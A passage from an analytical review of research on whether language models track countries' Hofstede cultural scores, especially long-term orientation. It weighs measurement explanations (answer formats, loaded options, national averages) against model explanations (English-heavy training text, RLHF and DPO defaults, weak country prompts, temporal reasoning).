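| Power distance | 40 to 80 | 23.5 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 30 to 92 | 24.7 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Long-term orientation | 14 to 88 | 34.6 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| Masculinity | 43 to 95 | 22.4 | −0.23 | 0.60 |

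Masculinity has the smallest average error but the worst correlation. Five of the six published scores lie between 43 and 66, so a model's scores can be fairly close to them without reflecting any differences between the countries. Long-term orientation has by far the largest error, partly because its published scores are the most spread out and partly because Luther and Brown's choice of constant makes the models' scores 16 points too low on average. Correcting the constant would still leave an error of about 30.

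Indulgence ties for first place on correlation but comes last on the deviation ratio. The models' scores roughly reflect which countries are more indulgent but exaggerate the differences, which worsens the ratio without affecting the correlation. Their average scores run from 12 for Iran to 79 for France, a range of 67 points, while the published scores span only 44.

Sukiennik and colleagues' ranking may be little evidence of how well models track differences between countries. Their models gave every country nearly the same score, so a dimension gets a good ratio mainly if that score happens to be close to the published average. A model could therefore do well on power distance while giving the same answers for Malaysians and Danes.

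### Countries, editions and formats

With only six countries, a single one can change how a dimension ranks. The models gave Japan the lowest average masculinity score of the six, at 41, although its published score of 95 is the highest. Without Japan, the correlation between the models' average masculinity scores and the published ones rises from −0.32 to 0.36. Leaving out Iran raises the correlation for long-term orientation from −0.24 to 0.39. Leaving out France raises the correlation for power distance from 0.36 to 0.70, because the models scored France at 27 instead of 68, similar to the United States. Removing the worst case always raises the correlation, but changes this large show that six countries provide little evidence for ranking these dimensions. The correlation for individualism is 0.91 with all six countries included.

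The edition of the country scores matters for individualism too. In the scores Kharchenko and colleagues used, Japan (62) is slightly more individualist than the United States (60). In the 2010 edition, Japan has 46 and the United States 91. Command R+ gave individualist advice to its American persona 72.4% of the time and to its Japanese persona 19.6% of the time. Kharchenko and colleagues treat this gap as a stereotype, which it may be, but it also fits the 2010 scores. Their correlations for individualism might therefore have been higher with that edition.

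Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, avoid the problem of the unknown constant by looking only at differences between two countries. They gave the Values Survey Module (VSM) to JEV, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each answer option rather than text. JEV answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched on age and gender. The table shows the Saudi score minus the American score when the survey was in English.

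| Dimension | JEV | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | −73.6 | −66 |
| Power distance | +36.8 | +55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +34 |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −16 |
| Masculinity | +9.6 | −2 |
| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | +10 |

The difference between the Saudi and American personas was furthest from the published one on long-term orientation, and it was in the wrong direction in all eight versions of the test, in both English and Arabic. The Saudi personas rated favours for friends as more important than the American ones did and were prouder of their country. Those two answers lowered the Saudi long-term orientation score by about 38 points relative to the American one, while the answers on thrift and persistence raised it by only about 5. The difference in indulgence was again exaggerated, at nearly three times the published one.

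But the reference for long-term orientation is uncertain. Asseri and Asseri compare a Saudi score of 36 with the American score of 26 from the 2010 edition. The 2023 edition puts the United States at 50, so unless the Saudi score rose as well, JEV had the direction right. A separate Saudi survey that they also cite gives 27, almost the same as the 2010 American score. None of the four larger published differences in the table depends on so few points.

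Personas can also change the ranking. When JEV's personas were given a gender and an age, its English answers covered 84.9% of the overall published difference between the countries, down from 95.7%. Describing a Saudi as elderly instead of young lowered the masculinity score by 87.7 points, a larger change than switching nationality produced on any dimension. A study that names only the country therefore measures something somewhat different from one that describes a whole person.

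Finally, success on a questionnaire may not carry over to open-ended answers. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reports that cultural role-playing brought commercial models closer to people's answers on Hofstede's questionnaire, but not consistently when the models answered in their own words. In the study of curiosity by Borah and colleagues, even the human questions did not follow the expected order on individualism. Mexico and Taiwan came out as the most individualist, so the dimensions cannot be ranked using that format.

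### Does the lean hide the tracking?

Long-term orientation might look hard to track only because models recommend the long-term option to nearly everyone. The advice results offer some support for this. Of the five dimensions tested, GPT-4's default lean is weakest on individualism, followed by uncertainty avoidance, masculinity, power distance and long-term orientation. Tracking gets worse in the same order, except that it is worse on power distance than on long-term orientation. A random ordering would fit at least this well about one time in 24. If the power distance correlations do have the wrong sign, the order fits perfectly, but GPT-4 itself would then track power distance best, despite its strong lean on that dimension.

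However, a strong lean limits movement in only one direction. If a model gives long-term advice 80% of the time, it has little room to give more of it to Japanese users, but it could give far less to Georgian users. The models Kharchenko and colleagues tested did not do so consistently.

The spread of the country scores doesn't explain the result either. The 36 long-term orientation scores in that study have a standard deviation of 17, compared with 21 to 24 for the other dimensions, so the models had less variation to track. But if they had been as sensitive to long-term orientation as to individualism, the narrower spread would have reduced the correlation only from 0.36 to about 0.27.

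Newer models can lean strongly toward one end of a dimension and still respond strongly to the user's country. In 2026, Jeripity Venkata found that three models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than survey answers from users' countries would predict. The excess was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The models still gave Indians much more collectivist advice than they gave Germans. This adaptation was only partly accurate, and for Japan it went too far, making the advice 0.43 points too collectivist.

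The results depend heavily on the topic. The advice was 1.85 points too individualist on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage, but 0.26 points too deferential on whether to challenge a manager. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise found that country prompts worked best on questions about religiosity and gender roles, but left persistent gaps on trust in institutions and democratic values. Models may do well on individualism partly because many of its test questions are about family and marriage, where differences between countries are well known.

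Long-term orientation also doesn't seem unusually hard to recognise in a statement. The people who checked Negru and colleagues' labels for debate statements, on a scale from −2 to +2, differed from each other by an average of 0.50 points for long-term orientation, compared with 1.16 to 1.20 for power distance, masculinity and individualism. These averages come from a tiny sample.

Surveys are the better test of whether the lean explains the poor results, because the VSM formula lets scores move in either direction. Scores from Luther and Brown's models did move both ways, but they mostly put countries in the wrong places. The lean probably hides some tracking in advice, where every question forces a choice between the poles, but the poor survey results must have another cause, either in the models or in the scale.

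## Explanations that blame the measurement

The poor results on long-term orientation may come from the tests rather than the models. Critics have blamed the answer formats, the wording of the options, the scoring formula and the use of national averages as the target. But Luther and Brown's models tracked individualism far better than long-term orientation on the same questionnaire. A flaw in the method can explain that gap only if it distorts the results for long-term orientation more than those for individualism.

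### Answers that change with the format

If the format is to blame, trivial changes to a question should change the models' answers, and a better format should reveal that models contain more information about countries than their answers suggest. There is good evidence for the first prediction but much weaker evidence for the second.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four answer options each. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold is low because countries' average answers are close together. One step on a four-option scale is 0.333, so a model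 reaches the threshold if it moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences that the models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote 100 cover letters in opposing tones for each dimension, such as long-term and short-term, and the models then rated the letters. The table shows how much four changes to the task affected the ratings.

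| Change to the task | Long-term orientation | Individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each letter separately or compare the two | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Offer 4, 5 or 6 answer options | 0.067* | 0.069* |
| Answer as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.367* | 0.293* |
| Explain the rating first or not | 0.770* | 0.178 |

(An asterisk marks effects with a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance.)

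The role and the explanation affected long-term orientation more than any other dimension, so format could explain why results are worse for this dimension than for individualism. The exact sizes of these effects are hard to interpret because, for the first and last rows, the printed formula multiplies each average by its share of the answers before subtracting. Unequal numbers of answers could therefore produce an effect by themselves. Asking for an explanation also changes more than the format, since a model may judge a letter differently when it has to give reasons.

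These experiments show that the level of a model's answers is unstable, but the differences between countries could still be stable. For example, a format that raised every country's score by 20 points would leave those differences, and therefore the correlation, unchanged.

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested country tracking in four formats, with five models and three countries: Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. The models answered the Values Survey Module (VSM) as a married, middle-class man under 50 with higher education. In two formats they chose from a list of options, in the usual order in one and reversed in the other. In the other two they responded in their own words to statements such as "Doing a service to a friend is of utmost importance", after an instruction to take a clear stance or to express themselves freely. GPT-4o then matched each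 response to one of the original options. A manual check of 200 responses found that 95.7% of the matches were correct.

The table gives the rank correlations for long-term orientation.

| Model | Usual options | Reversed options | Clear stance | Free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
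| Mistral Large 2 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| **Average** | **0.27** | **0.37** | **0.85** | **0.97** |

This is the best result for long-term orientation in any study so far, and the improvement is much larger than for individualism, which rose from 0.72 with the usual options to 0.92 with free responses. But it covers only three countries. Kabir and colleagues mark every correlation of 1.00 as statistically significant, although a random ordering of three countries would be correct one time in six. The five models may also have succeeded for the same reason. If they all made the German less willing to call himself "very proud" of his country, that alone would push Germany towards the top, where its published score is. The test did not include China, whose score the pride question lowers most.

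Free responses do not help in general. On uncertainty avoidance, the average correlation fell from 0.57 with the usual options to −0.30 with free responses. Repeating the experiment with 20 or more countries would show whether the gain on long-term orientation is real.

The answer format may also exaggerate default leans. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries, it chose the neutral option every time. Without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. CDEval has no neutral option, so part of the long-term lean could arise in the same way. However, a neutral answer is much less obvious for a question about pensions than for one about whose lives matter more.

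Some comparisons are still useful when answers are unstable. Dierking and colleagues used the same prompts throughout training, so they could still measure how training changed a model. Khan and colleagues themselves write that their work does not show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

### Loaded options

A test question is loaded if one of its answers sounds better whatever a person's values are. If CDEval's questions are loaded towards the long-term option, people everywhere should mostly choose it, as the models do, and the models should choose it less often when the short-term option is made more appealing.

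A good example is Wang and colleagues' question about job satisfaction and perks, where the short-term answer is that "immediate job perks and social recognition at work are essential to me". Social recognition is perhaps related to protecting one's "face", which belonged to the short-term pole in Bond's student survey. Otherwise the answer has nothing to do with tradition, family or favours. It mostly describes a short-sighted person.

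The question is also phrased so that the long-term answer begins with "Yes" and the short-term answer with "No". A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will therefore choose the long-term option. Neither swapping the order of the options nor removing them corrects for this, because "yes" is still the long-term answer.

Suppose instead that a man can put $500 into his pension or spend it in one of three ways:

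- He could buy a new phone.
- He could help a friend who once lent him money.
- He could pay his share of the village festival, as his father always did.

On a two-option test, choosing the phone, the friend or the festival over the pension would count as short-term, but only the friend and the festival involve the obligations and traditions that define short-term orientation. A model could always choose the pension over the phone and still choose the friend over the pension. CDEval's average score doesn't separate these cases.

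CDEval's published rules for checking questions do not require the two options to be equally reasonable. But some questions are fairer than the job question, such as the power distance question about disagreeing with a team leader, which gives a sensible reason for each answer. GPT-4 leaned about as strongly on power distance as on long-term orientation, so loaded options probably do not fully explain its leans.

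Dierking and colleagues tried to define the poles more carefully for the models that judged questions and free-form answers. Their short-term pole gives precedence to "established traditions, present obligations, and immediate benefits and enjoyment", which restores most of what the job question leaves out. The judge that decides whether a question concerns the dimension is told to "READ THE POLES NARROWLY". Immediate benefits are benefits that arrive soon, not the satisfaction of desires, and perseverance is persistence towards a future goal, not self-discipline in general. This should exclude questions that are about indulgence and restraint instead.

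A second judge scores the answers by the same definition. If a model tells the woman with the bonus to host the gathering because her parents are counting on her, the judge should count that as short-term advice even though it isn't impatient.

These instructions solve only part of the problem. The second judge is also given CDEval's original options as examples of the two poles, so its short-term example for the job question is still someone who wants perks and recognition. The model under test still answers the same one-sided question. The narrow definition also leaves out thrift and national pride, which two of the VSM's four questions measure, so the dimension becomes closer to simple patience.

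Loaded options may explain much of the default lean and some of the one-sided advice, but they can't explain the survey results, because the VSM has a separate question for each value.

### One model standing in for a crowd

The VSM formula uses average answers from many different people. Researchers who test a model usually average repeated answers from one simulated person, and these vary much less. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models 20 times each, without naming a country. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions it answered, and GPT-5.5 did so on 54%. DeepSeek V4 varied the most, giving the same answer every time on only 15%.

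Even if the model has accurate information about a country, repeating a question shows how consistent the model's answers are, not how much people there disagree. The table shows how people in three invented countries might rate the importance of thrift on the VSM's scale, where 1 is the most important.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 25% | 40% | 25% | 8% | 2% | 2.22 | 2 |
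| Country B | 15% | 38% | 32% | 12% | 3% | 2.50 | 2 |
| Country C | 10% | 33% | 37% | 15% | 5% | 2.72 | 3 |

The formula multiplies the thrift average by 40, so these answers put A about 11 points above B, and B about 9 points above C. A model that always gives the most common answer would erase the first difference and widen the second to 40 points. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 gave the United States, France and China exactly the same score.

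A model could also play a particular person rather than a typical one, which would be worse. Suppose people's answers to each of the four questions have a standard deviation of 1 point within a country, and the answers are unrelated to each other. The standard deviation of individual scores is then

$$\sqrt{40^2 + 40^2 + 25^2 + 25^2} \approx 67$$

That is nearly as large as the 74-point gap between Iran and Japan in the 2010 scores. For the average of 1,000 people, the corresponding figure is about 2 points. If a researcher picked one real person at random from each of Luther and Brown's six countries, the six people's scores would probably correlate with the published ones at only about 0.4, even if the published scores were perfectly accurate.

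Khan and colleagues' test of cultural prompting may have this problem. They told models to answer as people from 15 countries and compared the results with human survey data. Even with prompts optimised on real answers, the models were on average 1.94 times as far from the human data as the countries were from each other. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a country's population better than the models do. But if the human data were national averages, as seems likely, most individuals would also fail this test. Someone whose answers typically differ from the national average by 0.85 points on the four-point scale would get a ratio of about 2 or slightly more. With a simpler prompt, the models' ratio was 6.14, which is too high to explain this way.

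Coarse answers alone cannot fully explain the failure on long-term orientation. If a model knew every country's true averages but had to round each to a whole number, rounding would add errors of about 19 points to its scores and lower a perfect correlation across the six countries to roughly 0.8. The models' actual average correlation was −0.10. Rounding should also be slightly worse for individualism, because all four of its questions have a weight of 35, which raises the figure of 67 to 70, but the models tracked individualism far better.

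Researchers can avoid whole-number answers by using the probability a model gives to each option, as Asseri and Asseri did with JEV. Its long-term orientation scores still put Saudis and Americans in the wrong order, judged by the scores the study used for comparison. Researchers could also ask a model what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer and calculate the average from those percentages.

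### Is the national average the right target?

Few people closely resemble their country's average. A model could therefore match every national score and still misjudge most of its users.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) compared seven models' answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with those of 1,000 people. The models answered first without any information about the person, then with a profile that included age, education, occupation and continent. The profile brought the answers of five of the seven models closer to the person's own. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's answers, for example, rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

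Zhong and colleagues also counted how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own answers to those typical of the person's demographic group. Another real person from the same group would be closer about 50% of the time. When given profiles, GPT-5.1 was closer 80.8% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model, was closer 83.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping.

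That seems slightly unfair to the models. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, job, education and continent can hardly do better than guess what such people usually think, and a model that gave exactly the group's typical answers would score 100%. When GPT-5.1 had to infer the same details from a conversation, its rate fell to 32.4%, but its answers were further from the person's own than when it had no information.

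The result shows that a model can match country scores perfectly by treating every Japanese user as the average Japanese person.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment. They argue that what a group sees as its culture usually has little to do with social class or level of education, which some survey-based tests compare. For instance, Portuguese people of every level of education enjoy fado, a traditional style of song. They also object that such tests imply a model can handle only one culture.

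Their alternative is a set of 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. Their guidelines give the example of asking for the capital of stone soup. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% when prompted to assume a Portuguese context. It evidently has a good deal of knowledge about Portugal that it doesn't use unless the prompt mentions the country.

Neither argument does much to undermine country scores. If people of all classes share a culture, a national average is a reasonable summary of it. With cultural prompting, one model can also give answers for many countries, one at a time. A quiz about Portugal can't replace a test of values, since a model could answer any question about stone soup without being able to predict how Portuguese people weigh saving against helping a friend.

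Wightman and colleagues provide better evidence on how much countries matter. They compared their ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and scored how closely each person agreed with each model. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in these scores as 15 social factors combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and social factors together explained substantially more than either did alone, and the social factors could not fully account for the differences between countries. The models agreed most with richer and better-educated people and with those from more Western countries.

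Nationality is therefore more than a stand-in for education or income, at least in Europe, though it leaves a lot unexplained. The study measures which people the models resemble by default, not long-term orientation. The countries it covers are also fairly similar by world standards, so nationality might matter more in a global sample.

The best defence of country scores is that they compare societies and were never meant to describe individuals. Dierking and colleagues defend Hofstede's dimensions this way and point out that later studies found some of the same differences between countries in new samples. Wightman and colleagues describe a long-running dispute on the subject, in which Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argued that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) defended nations as powerful cultural units.

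Most of the variation in Falk and colleagues' patience index is within countries, but Americans were still about 1.2 standard deviations more patient than Iranians on average. Similarly, a model that describes Iran as more long-term oriented than Japan is probably wrong about the two societies, even though many Iranians are thriftier than many Japanese people. The objection to national averages applies equally to individualism, so it can't explain why models do much worse on long-term orientation.

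This objection is much stronger when country scores are used to decide what advice a particular user should get. That requires a scale that works for individuals. Dierking and colleagues mention one by Yoo and colleagues, which covers five of Hofstede's dimensions, including long-term orientation. Its developers report that it is reliable for single respondents. It would suit a model that answers as one person better than the VSM does, but researchers would also have to give the scale to real people in each country for comparison.

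## Explanations that blame the model

Flaws in the tests don't fully explain why models do so much worse on long-term orientation than on individualism, so part of the cause probably lies in the models. The four main candidates are too much English training text, post-training that rewards one kind of answer, country names that give a model too little information, and poor reasoning about time. A good explanation has to account for why most models favour the long-term pole when no country is named, and why their answers hardly track the differences between countries.

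### Too much English text

A language model is first trained to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it in English and from the United States. If a country rarely appears in that text, the model may learn little about what people there value and give American answers instead.

Sukiennik and colleagues compared each country's deviation ratio, which measures how well the models matched its culture, with the share of web content in its main language. They report a very strong correlation, but the United States alone could produce nearly all of it. English has far more web content than any other language, and the United States has a ratio of 1.99, while the other 19 countries average 0.82. Even if those 19 countries all had the same share of web content, the correlation would still be about 0.86.

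The order of the other countries matches the amount of web content less closely. Hindi and Tagalog have very little web content, yet India and the Philippines came fourth and sixth of the 20. Portuguese has much more, but Portugal came second to last, perhaps because most Portuguese text is Brazilian. A country's total economic output also correlates strongly with its ratio, though slightly less than web content does. China accounts for much of that difference, since it has a huge economy, relatively little web content and a poor ratio.

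The Chinese models also count against this explanation, because they matched American culture even better than the American models did, whether prompted in English or Chinese. Their developers may also have trained them on a lot of English text, but the extra Chinese text evidently did not make China the better match.

Kharchenko and colleagues compared languages with more than 1% of web content, those with 0.1% to 1%, and those with less. When GPT-4 answered translated dilemmas about uncertainty avoidance, the correlation with country scores was −0.66 for the first group, 0.31 for the second and −0.53 for the third, so the best-resourced languages did worst. But on individualism, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.71 for the best-resourced languages and 0.45 for all languages together. If the 36 languages were split equally, each group would have only 12, and a correlation between about −0.58 and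 0.58 could easily be chance. The results neither show nor rule out that more text helps.

The stronger objection is that American values can't explain the models' lean toward long-term orientation, because the United States scores low or in the middle on that dimension, depending on the edition.

Another version of the explanation avoids this objection. Training text includes a great deal of published advice about money, health and careers, so it is not a sample of what Americans value. Most of that advice probably recommends planning ahead, and few writers would tell the woman with the bonus to spend it on a party. American and Chinese models could learn the same long-term lean from such text.

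This version still doesn't explain why models track country differences in long-term orientation so poorly, because they learned about individualism from the same text and track it much better. Perhaps people write more about which societies are individualist than about which are thrifty. A search of the training data could test this, but no published study appears to have done one for long-term orientation.

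### Rewarding one kind of answer

In post-training, a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the same kind of preferences without a reward model.

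If the people rating answers slightly prefer prudent advice, these methods can turn that preference into a near-universal default. In theory, RLHF changes the odds of a long-term answer as follows:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Here *Δ* is how much more reward the long-term answer gets, and *β* is how heavily training weights reward against staying close to the original model. If the original model picks the long-term option 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and *Δ* is 0.16, training raises that share to 77% when *β* is 5 and to 97% when *β* is 20.

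The value of 0.16 comes from Dierking and colleagues, who trained a reward model on long-term orientation questions for which 75% of the preference labels favoured the long-term answer. The reward model scored that answer higher on at least 97% of the questions, including new ones, rather than on 75% of them. When 75% of the labels favoured the short-term answer instead, the typical gap was half as large, at 0.08. That might mean long-term answers are easier to reward, but it is a single comparison between two briefly trained models.

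Their main experiments tested how one-sided training affects a model's other abilities. They trained one copy each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each pole of CDEval's six dimensions. They used supervised fine-tuning for all three models and, in separate runs, RLHF for Llama-3.1 and DPO for GPT-4.1 mini. For long-term orientation, they trained on 229 questions and tested on another 256. The table gives Llama-3.1's average results over its twelve copies after supervised fine-tuning. It also shows the effect of further training on recognition alone, in which the copies practised saying which answer expresses which pole.

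| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both poles on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Follows requests in written answers (4 is balanced, 7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

(The 50% is a product of averaging copies trained in opposite directions.)

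Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps. By the end of training, the copies chose the option they had been trained on, regardless of which pole the prompt asked for.

The results for long-term orientation follow the same pattern. The copy trained towards the short-term pole could follow both poles on no more than 0.9% of the test questions. Steerability fell faster in this copy than in the one trained towards the long-term pole, which Llama-3.1 already favoured. Recognition training brought both copies back to at least 77%, but it mostly removed the short-term copy's trained default.

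Dierking and colleagues distinguish between a model that can't identify which answer fits the requested pole and one that can identify it but doesn't choose it. Most steering failures came with a recognition failure, which suggests that the model can't identify the right answer. But I doubt that the model lost the meaning of the poles. The recognition test shows the same two options as the steering test, so a model with a strong bias toward the short-term option would fail both. When the researchers removed the options and asked the copies to argue for the opposite pole in their own words, the answers still leaned toward the requested pole, scoring 5.12 out of 7. A small amount of recognition training also restored the ability, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn the poles.

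Results from a second dataset also weaken the case for a link between recognition and steerability. Its two poles were the majority opinions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on survey questions. One-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% but lowered steerability from 46% to 31%.

Weaker preference training can do less damage to steerability. With the weakest DPO setting, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the trained pole almost completely but remained more than 80% steerable. With the strongest setting, steerability fell below 25%. A developer could therefore train a model to strongly favour the long term by default and still be able to give short-term advice on request.

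Released models seem to be in roughly this state, which limits what post-training can explain. Dierking and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate one training signal, and they say the experiments are not meant to describe released models, whose training combines many goals. But GPT-4.1 mini was a released model before they trained it further, and it was already highly steerable towards either pole. The larger GPT-4.1 had a correlation of −0.60 with countries' long-term orientation scores in Luther and Brown's survey study. If GPT-4.1 is similarly steerable, it can answer from the short-term pole. It more likely lacks information about which countries are at that pole, or doesn't use that information.

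Post-training is therefore a plausible cause of the models' lean toward long-term orientation, but a weaker explanation for why they track differences between countries poorly. There is some evidence that post-training makes models less steerable. Sorensen and colleagues, cited by Dierking and colleagues, found that released chat models were less steerable than the models they were built from across a wide range of tasks, but they did not test long-term orientation separately.

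Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy for one-sided defaults, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each pole should appear, and the training penalises departures from that mix. In theory, the result is a compromise between the target and the mix that reward alone would produce. If reward alone gave 95% long-term answers and the target was 50%, giving the two equal weight would produce about 81%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved one dimension closer to its target, but the model learned to favour one pole of another dimension. The method could weaken the long-term lean, but Egyptian and Japanese users could still get the same mix of advice.

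### What a country's name tells the model

Cultural prompting leaves the model to supply a country's values, and the model may draw on a stereotype instead. Kharchenko and colleagues found that several of Llama 3's Belarusian personas mentioned Soviet themes, and that its Armenian persona quoted a saying that doesn't exist.

Stereotypes alone are a poor explanation for the results on long-term orientation, though. They usually exaggerate differences between countries, and the familiar ones about thrifty Germans and hard-working Japanese people would put both countries near the correct end of the scale. More likely, the model associates a country's name with food, politics and national pride, but hardly with how its people weigh saving against helping a friend.

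If so, models should do much better when the prompt describes the values. Dierking and colleagues' two datasets allow a rough comparison. Llama-3.1 could follow both poles on 88% of CDEval's questions, where the prompt described the pole, but on only 46% of the political questions, where the prompt named a group of voters. Its recognition score on the political questions was 13%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it seems to have often picked the same answer for both groups. The questions also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

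Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They turned each answer that real people gave to some World Values Survey questions into a short description of a value, then combined descriptions from the same person into a persona. To simulate Moldova, for example, they built personas from a sample of Moldovans, asked a model to answer other survey questions as each persona, and averaged the results.

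They tried this with 12 models and ten countries, including Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, the averages were closer to people's real answers than when the prompt gave only the country's name or a person's age, education and similar details. The improvement was greatest for countries that probably appear rarely in training text, such as Ghana.

Adding the person's nationality to the descriptions made only a modest further difference, so the descriptions already contained most of the information that nationality would have added. Written descriptions also worked much better than a list of the person's raw survey answers. The models seem able to turn stated values into suitable answers, but unable to infer those values reliably from a nationality.

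The method has the advantage of giving the model real data from the country it is simulating, so it is a good test of what the model lacks but not evidence that the model already contains more information about Ghana than its usual answers show. It also doesn't measure long-term orientation. The descriptions come from questions on two other scales, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. The first scale usually includes a question about national pride, so the personas might contain some relevant information, but probably little about thrift.

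The simulated answers were still much less varied than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this by spreading out the probabilities the model gave to each answer, then adjusting them to keep the average the same. This represents disagreement within a country more realistically, but it would not change a Values Survey Module (VSM) score because the formula uses only averages.

### Training on people's values

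Another way to supply the missing information is to train the model on it. In *PLURAL*, three language models turned the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. Each example has a request for advice, a reply the person would probably like and one they would probably dislike. The researchers used DPO to train separate versions of a small Llama 3.1 model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They scored each version's written decisions on 900 workplace and everyday dilemmas and compared the averages with that country's GLOBE scores.

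On average, training reduced the error on dimensions including future orientation. Giving the untrained model the user's country cut the overall error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance, while training cut it by at least 15.7%. Giving the untrained model the country's actual GLOBE scores, including the one for future orientation, often worked no better than giving it no country information. This is evidence against the idea that models only lack information about a country's values, although a list of numbers may be a poor way to supply it, as Abels and colleagues' results with raw survey answers suggest.

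Much of the improvement may not be specific to any country. On GLOBE's seven-point scale, the five countries' real profiles differ from each other by 0.494 points on average, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089, or 18% as much.

Training cut the error for India from 1.304 to 0.943. If the Indian model is typical, a model trained for one of the other four countries would differ from it by about 0.089 points. That model's error for India would be at most about 1.03, a fifth lower than before training. So at least three-quarters of India's improvement could have come from training on any of the five countries.

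Llama's match with countries' scores on future orientation could easily improve in this way. In Karinshak and colleagues' test, which uses the same kind of dilemma, American models' written answers averaged 6.20, higher than GLOBE's average for any region. If Llama also started that high, making it less future-oriented would bring it closer to every country's score.

Human evaluators from India and Japan judged the model trained for their country more typical of it than the untrained model 72% and 71% of the time. Brazilian evaluators did so 58% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. The evaluators did not compare models trained for different countries with each other, so these results don't show how specific the improvement is to each country.

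The training examples contained clear differences between countries. A simple classifier could use them to identify which of the five countries a person came from 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone preserved up to 30% of the differences between countries, instead of 18%. The loss therefore seems to come at least partly from the training method. This is better evidence that post-training can weaken country tracking than Dierking and colleagues' experiments, because the training here was meant to teach that tracking.

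*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), an older study, reports a larger success in less detail. GPT-3.5 played people from different cultures who discussed survey questions with an English-speaking character. The researchers used 41,000 examples from these conversations to train eight versions of GPT-3.5, one per culture. Measured over all six dimensions together, the trained models' answers to the VSM were closer to Hofstede's scores than GPT-4's were.

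One of the questions they discussed was whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, a goal Minkov and Hofstede place at the short-term end. The training may therefore have taught the models something about long-term orientation, but we can't tell from the combined distance whether it did. The researchers also chose the formula's constants to fit Hofstede's older data, so the distance depends partly on that choice.

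### Poor reasoning about time

Models might also do badly on long-term orientation because they reason poorly about time. A model that can't work out when a reward arrives, or how long a benefit lasts, can't sensibly weigh it against something available now. Some small models have this problem. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiments, two versions of Qwen3-4B often chose a payment that would arrive after the user's deadline.

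Random mistakes would not explain why more than 80% of the advice in Kharchenko and colleagues' study was long-term, because they pull the share towards 50%. Suppose a model would give long-term advice 90% of the time if it understood every dilemma, but it misreads one in five and picks an option at random for those. Its long-term share would fall to 82%, so the mistakes would make its long-term lean look smaller.

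The mistakes would also leave the order of the countries intact. If the same model would otherwise give long-term advice to 95% of Japanese users and 85% of Georgian users, the mistakes would change these figures to 86% and 78%. The gap would be smaller but still visible with enough questions.

Mistakes in one direction are a more plausible explanation. The original Qwen3-4B seemed to match distant deadlines with distant rewards, and a model that treated any mention of the future as a reason to pick the later option would lean long-term. But several larger models got nearly all the deadline questions right, so such mistakes are unlikely to be a general cause in current models.

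Poor reasoning about time may distort choices between dated payments, but it also explains little about the survey results on long-term orientation. None of the VSM's four questions on this dimension requires a date or a calculation, yet Luther and Brown's models still misplace countries on it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

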